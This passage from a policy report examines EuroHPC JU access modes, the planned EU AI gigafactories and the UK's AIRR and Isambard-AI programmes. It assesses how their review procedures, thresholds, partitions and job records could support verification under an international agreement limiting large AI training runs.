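This is still about 70% more than the 2025 figure, but no applicant can currently get it because EuroHPC JU has closed MareNostrum 5 and LUMI's GPUs to new allocations, owing to "exceptionally high demand". Neither the old maximum of 2.4 million nor the 4.6 million figure should be used as the current limit, because the limit depends on the machine and the month.

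### AI for science and EU-funded projects

Universities, public bodies and companies in EU-funded research projects have a separate route called AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects. Awards last six months. EuroHPC JU (2025) set six cut-off dates for 2026 and promised access within a month of each. Reviewers judge proposals on (1) excellence, (2) innovation and impact, and (3) the quality of the work plan. The call puts special emphasis on "ethical Artificial Intelligence", but ethics is not one of the three criteria.

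| Mode | Size of award | Longest award | Decision | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 2 working days | Eligibility, technical feasibility |
| Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4 working days | Eligibility, technical feasibility |
| Large Scale | More than 50,000 GPU-hours; maximum depends on the machine | 12 months | 10 working days after a cut-off | As above, plus innovation and impact |
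| AI for Science | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after a cut-off | As above, plus excellence and quality of the plan |

The science awards are measured in node-hours, and a node is one computer with several chips. EuroHPC's 7,869 GPU nodes average 3.85 GPUs each, so the awards range from roughly 77,000 to 350,000 GPU-hours. The smallest science award is therefore larger than any in Fast Lane. If the American flood group were at a European university, its request for 8,000 GPU-hours would be far too small. It might instead try Development Access, an older mode for improving code and algorithms, which offers 800 to 4,500 node-hours after a technical check.

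Reviewers in these modes mostly apply a pass mark. In an earlier AI mode, they scored proposals from 0 to 5 on each of three criteria, and a proposal needed at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total (EuroHPC JU, 2024). Proposals that passed received computing time in the order they were submitted, until the machine was full. The current science call also awards time in order of arrival.

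### Prizes and grants that replace the review

Some applicants skip the expert evaluation. The European Innovation Council (EIC) funds startups with new technology through its EIC Accelerator. According to EuroHPC JU's June 2025 presentation *AI Factories Access Policy*, applications based on the Accelerator's "challenge" awards pass "without further evaluation" and have priority. The presentation describes the same treatment for EU-funded research projects in the science mode. It also states that all applications in that mode go through peer review, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption unless the earlier review for the EU grant counts.

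The shortcut saves the most time in the Large Scale mode, because the other two industrial modes have no expert evaluation to skip. It is unclear whether winners also skip the technical check, though a host centre would presumably still want to know whether the winners' software runs.

EuroHPC time has also been part of a prize. Four startups, which LUMI announced as the winners of a contest, shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo, to use over 12 months. If they split the hours equally, each would get 2 million. Three of the winners, Unbabel, Tilde and Textgain, work on translation, chatbots and the analysis of text such as hate speech.

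These shortcuts make sense for EuroHPC JU because a jury has already judged the company, and a second panel would mostly repeat the work. An agreement could also accept an earlier review, but only if the earlier reviewers had examined the same facts. A jury that funds a startup looks at its technology and market prospects. It may decide long before the company knows how large a model it will train or which existing model it will adapt. If the company later asks for 2 million GPU-hours, an inspector would learn very little about the training run from the earlier approval.

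### The 30% limit on industrial AI

The June 2025 presentation also gives a limit for the industrial modes as a whole. They may use up to 30% of the EU's share of access time, and AI for Science may use up to 25%. On a machine where the EU controls half the time, an even division would leave industrial AI with

0.30 × 0.50 = 15%

of the total. Where the EU has 35%, the result is 10.5%.

The limits have become looser for AI. *Compute for Good* describes the December 2023 policy, which gave the first AI mode up to 20% of the time on computers with AI accelerators. The two newer limits add up to 55%, but they apply to the EU's share of all the machines, so the percentages are not strictly comparable.

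The industrial limit keeps AI companies from crowding other scientists off the machines. It would do little for a treaty, because it is a percentage, and the computing time it allows grows with the hardware. The 27,104 GPUs due at the start of 2026 would increase the total number of GPUs, and the GPU-hours available to industrial AI, by almost 90% without any change in the rules. Only the maximum for each machine stops one company from getting a large part of the industrial share.

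### Civilian use, ethics and security

EuroHPC JU's first access policy had a clear rule on military work, but only for paying customers. *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures* (Axner, 2021) presents this version, which the governing board adopted in March 2021. Companies could buy time "exclusively for civilian applications", and the policy excluded countries and people under an EU embargo. A EuroHPC JU call (2025) lists a third amendment to the policy, from July 2024. The 2021 wording is therefore good evidence of the civilian rule's origin, but not of its present scope.

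At least one host centre has kept this idea in its rules. The acceptable use policy of Discoverer, a supercomputer in Bulgaria, includes "civilian-use restrictions" among its principles for commercial work. Such a rule would stop a company from designing a missile on the machine, but not from training a very large chatbot for the public, which is civilian work by any ordinary definition. An agreement on large training runs would need a separate rule to cover civilian training of this kind.

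Most of the conditions that users meet in practice come from the centre that runs the machine:

- CINECA's *EuroHPC Projects* warns applicants that centres may restrict eligibility further than EuroHPC JU does. CINECA, which runs Leonardo, also notes that EuroHPC time is solely for research and development.
- IZUM, which runs Vega in Slovenia, requires users to keep to the goals and the description of work on which they got access. They must also protect their passwords and obey the law.
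- LUMI (2026) requires good research practice and can refuse to open an account for someone.

The condition at Vega is the most useful of these for an agreement, because it makes an undeclared change of purpose a breach of the rules. But a centre can prove a breach only if the project description is precise enough to compare with the jobs. A Large Scale proposal may be precise enough. Playground applications are brief and approved quickly, which saves time at the start of a project but leaves an inspector less to check later. If the Tallinn startup had written only that it would "test AI models for flood risk", almost any training job could have fit that description.

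LUMI has the right to refuse someone an account before their work begins. Inspectors would also need someone to stop a job that was already running, perhaps at night and on a machine in another country. An agreement would have to settle in advance whether whoever does this works for EuroHPC JU, the host centre or the inspectorate.

### From three modes to three grades of permission

EuroHPC JU had awarded time to 2,334 projects by January 2026, or about 570 a year since its first machines opened. International inspectors could hardly study that many code bases and datasets every year, and most of the projects would not need it. Review that grows with the size of the request, as EuroHPC's does, would let inspectors concentrate on a few. The table adapts EuroHPC's three industrial access modes to an agreement.

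| Grade | EuroHPC JU's nearest mode | Possible procedure under an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Playground | The user declares the project. Software checks the licence, and the machine stops when the permitted computing runs out. |
| Quick check | Fast Lane | Within four working days, a technical officer checks the chip, the largest training run and any existing model that the user will adapt. |
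| Full review | Large Scale | Inspectors examine the code and data and approve the run before it starts. |

EuroHPC JU has offered Playground since April 2025. It is close to automatic because applicants don't compete and the check takes two days, though somebody reads each application.

Two other features would be worth copying. Applicants know in advance how long a decision should take, whereas the draft by Scher and colleagues sets inspectors no deadline. The pass mark also suits a permit better than a ranking would, since a harmless flood model should not lose its permission because another harmless one is more original. The scoring would need one change, because under the 2024 rules a proposal with the lowest passing score on two criteria could still succeed by doing well on the third. In a treaty review, each safety requirement would need its own firm minimum, so that an excellent plan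 for using the model could not make up for poor control of its weights.

One office also handles the EU's share of computing time on machines in many countries, which would make it easier to add up a company's awards. In November 2026 EuroHPC JU's *Documents* listed a decision approving the supplier of a new peer-review platform. If the platform recorded which model each request was for, officials could see when a company was training one model through a series of small awards. They would still not see the time that host countries award themselves.

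### Size, scarcity and risk

The main weakness of this template is that EuroHPC JU grades its review by the cost of the computing and the effort of reviewing the request. *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a EuroHPC JU presentation from March, states that the AI modes are meant to give startups and smaller companies fast access with "minimal administrative overhead". A panel reads the large requests because a mistake would waste a lot of machine time. Granted estimates that a Large Scale award would cost between $150,000 and more than $15 million if bought commercially.

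Review takes longer in the older modes for general scientific computing than it does for AI companies. A climate group that asks for 20,000 node-hours, or roughly 77,000 GPU-hours, in Regular Access waits four months for a decision. In Extreme Scale Access, the mode for the largest simulations, the wait is six months. An AI company can ask for millions of GPU-hours and have an answer two weeks after the cut-off. The length of the review therefore doesn't reflect the danger of an AI model. EuroHPC JU answers AI companies sooner because the EU wants them to grow quickly.

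Under the 2021 policy, customers who bought time at roughly market prices needed no peer review, and EuroHPC JU could reserve up to 20% of its resources for commercial use. This is reasonable when the problem is scarcity, since a price also limits demand and brings in money to run the machine. But payment doesn't make a dangerous training run safer, so an agreement would have to apply the same review to paid and free computing.

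Still, the size of a request is a reasonable place to start. Training runs that use more computing tend to cost more and produce more capable models, so an agreement could keep EuroHPC JU's system of bands but change the limits. The present limits would be too loose for the strictest proposals. Fast Lane awards 50,000 GPU-hours after a technical check. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that supplies about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, seven times the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval.

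New limits would not solve the problem of small but sensitive projects. Article VIII of that draft restricts some research on more efficient training at any scale, while EuroHPC JU's reviewers give credit for innovation. A startup with a promising way to halve the computing that language models need could test it in Playground without any expert reviewing the idea, then use the results to strengthen its application to the Large Scale panel.

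An agreement would therefore need reasons other than size to review a project more closely. These could include the subject of the research and the capabilities of an existing model that the user plans to adapt. Some large requests could also get a lighter review. Suppose the Tallinn startup asks for 600,000 GPU-hours to run its finished flood model on forty years of satellite images. Because this involves no training, a quick check might be enough, as long as the centre can confirm that the chips are only running the model. If the same startup asks for 5,000 GPU-hours to test a new training method for general-purpose models, the request should go to full review.

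This would somewhat slow EuroHPC JU's smallest access mode, which is meant to be fast. Somebody would have to decide what each 5,000-hour request was about, and a two-day technical check leaves little time for that. The quickest solution would be to add a few yes-or-no questions to the form, with full review for anyone who answers yes. An applicant with something to hide would answer no, so inspectors would also have to examine the code run under a random sample of the automatic approvals.

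## EU AI gigafactories and commercial frontier training

EuroHPC JU's AI Factories divide public supercomputers among many fairly small projects. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would be several times larger, and groups of companies would build and run them, mostly to sell computing. One of their purposes is to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. An agreement on AI training would therefore have to account for sites where a hospital's research project and a frontier training run share the same chips.

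The legal basis is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since January. It defines a gigafactory as a facility that can handle "the complete lifecycle, from development to large-scale inference, of very large AI models", where inference means running a finished model. The regulation's preamble describes even the most advanced AI Factories as suited mainly to "middle-range" models. The chip numbers in the table come from the specifications in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

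| | AI Factory | AI gigafactory |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | About 24,000 in the most powerful, JUPITER in Germany | At least 25,000 or 40,000 at first, later 75,000 or 100,000 |
| Builder and operator | The EU and member states buy the machine, and a computing centre runs it | A consortium led by industry |
| Public money | Pays for the machine | Buys computing time |
| Public share of the time | 35–50% for the EU, the rest for host countries to assign | Depends on how much time public bodies buy |
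| Main purpose | Research, and innovation by smaller firms | Training and running very large models for paying and public customers |

### What is already law

The regulation limits the EU's contribution to 17% of the capital cost of the computing equipment. Participating states must at least match it, and the consortium covers the remaining investment and the running costs. The EU can either help pay for the equipment and own the corresponding part for at least five years, or commit in advance to buying computing time of the same value. The EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to what they paid.

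EuroHPC JU's governing board decides how to use the EU's computing time, within limits the regulation sets. Users must be based in a member state or in a country associated with one of three EU programmes. Access is free for public bodies, for smaller companies' own innovation and for industrial research that those programmes fund, so the Tallinn startup could train its flood model at no charge. The board must also reserve capacity for EU-funded research and correct any serious imbalance between kinds of user.

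The regulation also allows the EU to give free computing time to European projects that develop open frontier models. EuroHPC JU would choose them through an EU-wide competition, and the winners would have to make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. The regulation does not limit the size of training runs. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bars governments from hosting or funding prohibited work, so such a competition could put the EU itself in breach.

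### What is under tender

The call has two lots, one for four medium-sized gigafactories and one for three large ones. EuroHPC JU had earlier told member states that bidders could choose between a payment towards equipment and a purchase of computing time, but the final specifications provide only for the purchase.

For each medium-sized project, the EU offers €100 million in the first phase and up to €400 million for the later expansion. The amounts for a large project are twice as high, and the states at least match all of them. Only the first phase has firm EU funding:

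(4 × €100 million) + (3 × €200 million) = €1 billion

Another €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028. The 17% limit could reduce these sums. A large gigafactory would have to spend about €5.9 billion on computing equipment to reach its full €1 billion under that limit, but EuroHPC JU estimates the whole investment at €4–5 billion or more per site.

The public side buys managed services that include technical support and software. In the first contract, half of the public side's computing time on a medium-sized site, and 40% on a large one, goes to ready-made services such as access to finished models. Researchers who want to train models would use the rest.

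How large the public share turns out to be depends on the price. Suppose a large consortium charges €2 per GPU-hour, a figure chosen only for illustration. The €400 million from the EU and the states would buy 200 million GPU-hours over five years. In that time the site's first 40,000 H100-equivalents could supply

40,000 × 8,760 × 5 ≈ 1.75 billion GPU-hours,

so the public side would control about 11%. At €4 per hour it would control less than 6%. According to non-binding slides from EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), public buyers may also resell their time, so even some of the public share could end up with paying customers.

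### How the private share is sold

The specifications set no prices for commercial customers, so the consortium negotiates its own. Its business plan has to work in the long term without public operating subsidies. The consortium may sign up anchor customers, which are large buyers, possibly including the global cloud companies, whose commitments make the site easier to finance. An anchor customer can run its own partition of the machine and sell services from it, and those services may be exempt from the EU's rules on sovereignty and data location.

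EuroHPC JU requires a gigafactory's operator to screen users across the whole facility "without exception", including the customers of a cloud company that rents a partition. A public governance body, with members from the European Commission and the states that provide funding, must approve any access agreement with a non-EU entity that might raise concerns about the Union's interests or security. The June slides would limit access to users from "like-minded" countries, but the specifications, which prevail where the two differ, mention a global user base subject to screening.

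This screening is much broader than anything NAIRR does with a company's cloud, but it concerns who the customers are, so a French AI company with French owners would probably pass easily, whatever it planned to train.

### What is only announced

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) announced up to seven sites and more than €20 billion in private investment. Selection is due in early 2027, with operations to begin within 18 months. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that an earlier informal call drew 77 proposals. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that 18 member states are taking part in the joint purchase. Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain are candidates to host the large sites.

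Bids for both lots were originally due on 12 November 2026. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU gave 3 December as the deadline for large sites and moved the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027, because some governments needed longer to approve their budgets. The June slides allow about seven weeks for evaluation, so a winner is unlikely before late January 2027. If the medium-sized projects sign their contracts in spring 2027 and use the full 18 months, they will open in autumn 2028.

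### How long a frontier run would take

A training run of 10^26 FLOP is about a fifth the size of the largest runs of 2025. Since EuroHPC JU has not chosen any sites, the minimum chip numbers in the tender are the best basis for an estimate. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a large gigafactory at full size would perform

100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

and finish the run in about 29 days. The table applies the same assumptions to the other sizes, and adds the time needed to reach 10^24 FLOP, the ban threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

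| Site | H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 122 days | 29 hours |
| Medium-sized, first phase | 25,000 | 117 days | 28 hours |
| Large, first phase | 40,000 | 73 days | 18 hours |
| Medium-sized, full size | 75,000 | 39 days | 9 hours |
| Large, full size | 100,000 | 29 days | 7 hours |

These times assume that one customer has every chip and nothing breaks. A customer with half the chips would need twice as long. A large project may also spread its chips over several sites as long as one has 75,000, and a run at that main site would take 39 days.

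Under the specifications, bidders should reach a utilisation above 85% in training. This target seems to measure the share of time the chips are busy rather than how close they come to peak speed, because EuroHPC JU treats a low figure as a sign of delays in loading data or in the network. It therefore probably does not reduce the 29 days to 14, as 85% of peak speed would.

JUPITER could also pass 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day if one project had all of it, but the AI Factories cap what a project may use. By contrast, EuroHPC JU asks gigafactory operators to try to provide a "single, undivided allocation" when public authorities need one to train a large foundation model. Commercial customers can negotiate something similar.

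### Permission for a site, a partition or a job

A government could reasonably register a whole university computer as a research site under an agreement, but at a gigafactory, permission would have to apply to something smaller than the site. Registering the whole gigafactory for research would exempt the training that the agreement is supposed to limit. If inspectors instead classed the whole site as prohibited, they would cut off the flood startup, the hospitals and every public office that uses a finished model there.

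An agreement could confine permitted work to a partition, a fixed group of chips. Inspectors could check the partition's size and cut its fast connections to the rest of the building. Operators will already be familiar with partitions because anchor customers will have them. But the operator schedules public jobs alongside commercial ones, with no particular chips reserved for public use. An agreement would therefore have to require a separate research partition, which would leave some chips idle whenever researchers had little to run.

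The partition would also have to be very small under a strict agreement. The number of H100s that need a full year to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation is

10^24 ÷ (31.5 million seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 80,

less than 0.1% of a large gigafactory. With a ban at 10^27 FLOP, which two of the other proposals suggest, the same calculation gives about 80,000 chips. A partition could then hold most of the site without anyone being able to break the ban within a year. So partitions alone would be enough only under the loosest proposals.

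Under stricter ones, permission would have to apply to individual jobs. Suppose three customers use a full-size site at the same time. The Tallinn startup tests a flood model on 64 chips, a ministry translates documents with a finished language model, and an AI company starts a seven-week training run of 10^26 FLOP on 60,000 chips. The startup could have automatic permission up to a metered limit. The ministry could have a general permission for inference if inspectors can confirm that its chips are not being used for training. The AI company would need a licence under the looser proposals, and the draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit its run.

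For this to work, the operator would need to know about every job, but it may know little about what happens in an anchor customer's partition beyond how busy the chips are. The regulation requires the host to send EuroHPC JU an annual audit report and data on use, but only for the EU's share of computing time. An agreement would have to extend job records to the commercial share, much as the tender already extends user screening to it. The records would also have to name the model each job trains.

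A request for an undivided allocation would be a useful trigger for closer review. A public authority has to discuss such a request with the operator in advance, and few projects other than very large training runs or simulations need tens of thousands of connected chips at once. Commercial contracts could require the same advance notice.

The specifications also require operational data from the site's core activities, including metadata and telemetry (automatic measurements from the machines), to stay in the EU and be protected from unauthorised foreign access. This would be an obstacle for American and Chinese inspectors, who would want these records. The EU could authorise the inspectors to read them on site, but the operators' contracts would have to provide for it.

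The June slides provide some precedent for foreign conditions on the chips, since they require bidders who use American processors to comply with any US restrictions on their use. They also prohibit moving the hardware to another site without public consent, a rule that would help keep a treaty's chip register accurate.

### European capability and the cost to researchers

Supporters of gigafactories point to Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) reports that more than 80% of the EU's most important digital technology, from products and services to infrastructure and intellectual property, comes from countries outside the Union. If the next frontier models need several times as many chips as JUPITER has, European developers without a gigafactory would have to train them on foreign-owned clouds.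 The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, supports the plan for this reason.

The programme could also be good value for public money. Up to €10 billion from the EU and the states is supposed to attract twice as much from investors. Public bodies pay for services over five years, starting only when a site is ready, so they bear less risk from delays than the owner of a supercomputer would. But the capability would be less European than the programme's promotion suggests if American cloud companies rented much of the capacity, as the tender allows.

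Researchers have reason to worry about their share of a gigafactory, because the EU and the states together might control a tenth of its time, far less than the EU alone has on an AI Factory's machine. In absolute terms, the difference is smaller. At the illustrative price of €2 per GPU-hour, the EU's firm €1 billion would buy 100 million GPU-hours a year across seven sites. That is about as much as its share of all the AI Factory machines running in January 2026, although the chips differ. Researchers would gain time if gigafactories were added to the AI Factories, but they could lose time if the EU paid for the later expansion by buying fewer public supercomputers. Some of the new time would also go to ready-made services that are of little use for research on training.

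The shift would also make an agreement harder to negotiate. A university computing centre would lose little from a treaty banning frontier training, since it hardly did any. A gigafactory consortium, however, will have borrowed billions based on the customers it expects, and a ban could take away some of the largest. The consortium might replace them by selling more inference, which it is also expected to offer under the tender, but its lenders and host government would still have an interest in a high threshold for the ban or a generous exemption from it.

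The EU will have most influence over the operators before it pays for the expansion. That money will come through new contracts from 2028 at the earliest, and EuroHPC JU could make job-level records and access for inspectors a condition of signing them. Operators that had already sold time on their first 25,000 or 40,000 chips without such conditions would probably ask for compensation.

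## The UK AI Research Resource and Isambard-AI: staged release of computing time

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) has tried releasing large awards of computing time in stages. Its Innovator route required teams new to the programme to spend their first month on trial and show that they could use their GPU-hours before receiving the rest. The University of Bristol runs the programme's largest machine but could not release those hours itself, because outside bodies award the time. An agreement on AI training could use both the trial month and the separation between the machine's operator and the bodies that award time, though the trial would have to test something other than a team's ability to use its hours.

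### The machines in Bristol and Cambridge

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each combines an ordinary processor with a GPU of the H100's generation. In a year they could supply

5,448 × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours.

Cambridge's older machine, Dawn, has 1,024 Intel GPUs. In October 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funding body, replaced Dawn with Zenith in the calls that were still open. Zenith had its first users in August, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* (2026). insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported that the £36 million investment would increase the Cambridge centre's computing power sixfold.

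There seems to be no official count of Zenith's GPUs, but the size of one part follows from its entry in a public ranking. Capacity's *AMD powers 41% of new Top500 systems* reports that two systems, ranked 67 and 68, belong to Zenith. TOP500 (2026) gives the second of them 156,672 cores, a figure that appears to include the compute units inside each GPU. A Zenith node has 128 processor cores and eight AMD MI355X GPUs with 256 compute units each:

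128 + (8 × 256) = 2,176 cores per node

156,672 ÷ 2,176 = 72 nodes, or 576 GPUs

Zenith probably has around 1,150 GPUs, assuming it is about the same size as the system ranked one place higher. AIRR may not have all of them, since a second national programme shares the cost. A treaty's chip register would need the official number rather than this estimate.

### Small awards

The table lists AIRR's main routes since late 2025. All projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

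| Route | GPU-hours | Who may apply | Permitted use | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 in 3 months | UK universities, firms of any size, charities and public bodies | First projects, testing of code and methods | One member of staff |
| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 in 3 months | UK-registered micro, small and medium firms | Developing AI products before launch | One member of staff |
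| Innovator (closed January 2026) | 50,000–150,000 in 6 months | As for Gateway | Larger AI research and development projects | Other applicants |
| AI Open Access (closed July 2026) | 50,000–1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | UK-based researchers and developers in universities, industry and the public sector | AI in priority fields of science | Other applicants |

Suppose a flood research team at a British university wants 10,000 GPU-hours through Gateway. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, the team's leader needs an employment contract that outlasts the project, and every member needs a work email address containing their name. The reviewer asks what is new about the team's use of AI, who will benefit from the results and how the project supports government policy.

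Staff then sort the applications into three tiers. They award time to the top tier first, with priority for newcomers, and then to the middle tier, drawing lots when there isn't enough time for everyone. They make new awards every two weeks, and the team could expect access about a month after applying.

Drawing lots is a fair way to share scarce computing time among similar projects, but it would make no sense for deciding which projects to permit. An agreement would have to separate these decisions, with one body ruling on whether a project is allowed before the programme decides whether to give it any time.

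Rapid Access is faster. Under the version of the call for small and medium firms, UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, staff review applications weekly and aim to give access within two weeks. They check that the project is in scope, that AIRR would add value and that nobody has raised concerns about the firm's compliance information. Under guidance from a year earlier, the same process could take two months (UKRI, 2025).

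Projects on either route can request a single top-up of 50% once they have used more than 90% of their hours, which raises the maximum to 15,000 or 30,000 hours, depending on the route. UKRI mentions a new subsidy assessment at that point, but not a new review of the project's purpose. Researchers may also submit any number of Gateway applications, provided each stands alone. As with NAIRR, an inspector would have to add up the awards and check whether they all served the same model.

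### Innovator and the trial month

UKRI's Innovator call, *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers*, offered 2 million GPU-hours, enough for 40 of the smallest awards or 13 of the largest. Businesses of any size could apply, including large AI companies, which NAIRR's standard list and EuroHPC's free industrial modes exclude.

UKRI first planned to use two reviewers from the AI and supercomputing community. By December 2025 it had switched to distributed peer review, in which applicants judge each other's proposals. Each applicant received about five proposals, and a team that missed the review deadline forfeited its own application. According to UKRI's *AIRR access* (2025), reviewers read only proposals from a different pool, so they could not improve their own ranking by marking a rival down, and anyone who gave consistently low scores without clear reasons risked rejection.

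This method finds expert reviewers quickly, and the precautions seem sensible for a competition. The reviewers considered scope, potential, benefits to the wider AI community, the computing estimate and ethics. However, they were all applicants who wanted time on the same machines for ambitious AI work, and nobody asked them to look for research that a treaty might prohibit.

The trial applied to the successful teams. UKRI expected them to have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award already. If a team had not, the first month of its Innovator award would serve as "a similar assessment period", and UKRI would hold back the full amount until the team's use had proved "feasible and scalable". Its example of proof was that the project had consumed at least 10,000 GPU-hours. To do that in a month, a team has to keep about 14 chips busy:

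10,000 ÷ 730 hours ≈ 14

UKRI did not specify how many hours a team would receive during the trial, who would judge the result or what would happen to a team that failed.

### Larger awards without a trial

The largest awards have relied on written evidence instead. In late 2025, UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* for AI in science offered awards of 200,000 to 1 million GPU-hours, and two independent panellists judged each proposal. Its successor, the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026), raised the maximum to 1.4 million GPU-hours and used distributed peer review.

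The 2026 call had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. It gave priority to fusion energy, materials, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. AI for scientific discovery had previously come under the Innovator route. By July 2026, *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*, from BriCS (the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre), omitted Innovator from its list of routes.

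Applicants had to describe their previous use of GPUs and show that their research could not progress without more computing. The call did not include an assessment month, so an award of 1.4 million GPU-hours could start without the test that UKRI had planned for an award of 50,000. This may be reasonable for experienced teams.

The call introduced usage quotas over a project's lifetime to share the machine fairly, but their size is not public. If a team had to spread the largest award evenly over a year, it would have 160 chips on average and could not finish a huge training run in a few weeks.

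### Subsidy law

Free computing gives a company an advantage over its competitors, so AIRR has to follow the Subsidy Control Act 2022. Businesses must state their project's full cost and any earlier subsidies. The free computing may then make up only a certain share of that cost, and the company pays the rest. These are the limits that UKRI (2025) set for Gateway:

| Company size | Feasibility studies and industrial research | Experimental development |
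|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 25% |

Suppose a small flood-forecasting company receives 20,000 GPU-hours under Rapid Access, worth £40,000 at an illustrative £2 each. If the work is industrial research, the whole project must cost at least

£40,000 ÷ 0.70 ≈ £57,000,

and the company has to find about £17,000. If the work counts as experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the minimum cost is about £89,000 and the company's share rises to £49,000. Universities do not have to contribute, and only research organisations may use AIRR for fundamental research.

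The limits therefore become stricter as a project gets closer to market, whether or not the model is dangerous. A large company could train a risky model on AIRR if it paid enough of the project's other costs. The cost statements might still help an inspector, who could question a firm that declares a small flood project but employs twenty language-model engineers on it.

Subsidy law has also left a contradiction in the rules. The University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which every user of Isambard-AI accepts, forbid "any commercial use", but Rapid Access exists to help firms develop products. The ban comes from the grant that funded Isambard-AI, which was mainly meant to support AI safety research and computing for universities and public bodies. An offer letter may resolve the conflict for an individual firm, but the university would find it hard to enforce a rule that conflicts with a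 whole access route.

### Research security and export control

Applicants also have to complete a section on "trusted research", which reviewers do not score. UKRI's *Trusted research and innovation* defines trusted research as protecting British research, people and infrastructure from theft, manipulation and exploitation, including by hostile states. In its general principles, UKRI expects formal agreements between project partners, and proportionate controls where a team member's affiliations pose a risk.

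The Bristol user contract is more specific and requires users to comply with British and American export controls and the National Security and Investment Act 2021. British sanctions rules and American export law also restrict use by nationals of certain countries. Users may not process information above OFFICIAL, the lowest level of government classification. The university relies on users' answers to its security questions and makes them wholly responsible for export compliance, including for the project's output.

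One of these conditions would suit an agreement well. Users may transfer data only to and from locations that they have declared and the university or UKRI has approved. Sending a trained model's weights anywhere else would be a breach, and an inspector could ask for the list of approved locations. The centre would still need a way to detect when a model is transferred out.

### One body runs the machine and others award the time

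BriCS runs Isambard-AI and supports its users, but it is "not permitted to grant or extend" their allocations or change their end dates, according to its *Applying for Access*. Most projects have to ask UKRI and the business and science department, BIST, while startups with time from Sovereign AI, a government initiative, have to ask Sovereign AI. Running the machine and allocating its time are not completely separate, because the University of Bristol can award time to its own permanent academics, in considerably smaller amounts than Gateway provides.

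This arrangement makes favouritism harder. In Bristol, a national project that needs more time has to request it from another organisation, which then has a record of the request. A centre that could add hours on its own authority might quietly help a colleague or an industrial partner.

An inspector could also compare the GPU-hours awarded by UKRI and the other bodies with the GPU-hours recorded by BriCS. Suppose the awards came to 30 million in a year, but BriCS recorded 38 million and metered electricity use was consistent with the higher figure. Maintenance and testing might explain part of the gap, but BriCS would have to account for the rest. If one office both awarded and recorded the time, it could adjust the two figures to match.

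The separation offers little protection against the British government, which funds the machine, takes part in the main allocation decisions and can pause projects for urgent national work. The records are also less separate than they appear, because the application portal described in UKRI's *AIRRPortal guidance* (2025) runs at an Isambard web address. Inspectors would want UKRI to keep its own copy of every award record.

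Inspection rights are also uneven. Under the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, an extract from the grant terms, the funder can examine records to check how the university spends the grant, but the grant's definition of the project excludes users' research on the machine. The user contract partly fills this gap by requiring users to provide information about their software, data and results when the university reasonably requests it to verify compliance. The university can also suspend users who seem to be breaking the terms, and halt a running program to protect its legitimate interests, the system or other users.

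This is a better starting point for verification than a NAIRR group's report on its own work. It does not extend to foreign inspectors, since the university may share project details only with UKRI or when a British authority requires it. But the university can change the terms by posting a new version, so a treaty duty could apply to existing users without a new contract for each project.

### The July 2026 cloud call

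In July 2026 AIRR also began to offer commercial cloud computing. The UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) was open for one week and had about 20 places for small and medium firms, each worth up to £400,000 in credits. At the same illustrative price of £2 per GPU-hour, the largest award would buy 200,000 GPU-hours, more than the Innovator maximum. The call did not mention a trial period.

BIST selects the projects. The Hartree Centre, a public computing centre, distributes the credits, and approved cloud companies supply the machines. Assessors score national benefit, likely impact, the difference AIRR would make and the team's ability to deliver the project safely. If far too many firms apply, they filter the applications on national benefit and safe delivery, then hold a ballot. The department intended to use a simplified legal route for research and development subsidies.

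The call has a much harsher penalty than the other routes. Users who break its system operating procedures may face civil or criminal liability, including imprisonment. The government shares the details only with successful applicants, so it is unclear whether using the credits for an undeclared model would be an offence.

Firms must also take part in surveys and interviews about their progress. Outside evaluators normally anonymise the answers before BIST sees them, which should encourage honest feedback but means an inspector couldn't use them to check what a particular firm trained. The inspector would have to rely on the cloud companies' bills and logs.

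### Staged release under an agreement

UKRI's trial month tested whether a team could use the machine. Someone secretly training a language model could pass as easily as the flood team, since both would use 10,000 GPU-hours. A treaty version would also have to check whether the team used the machine for what it had declared.

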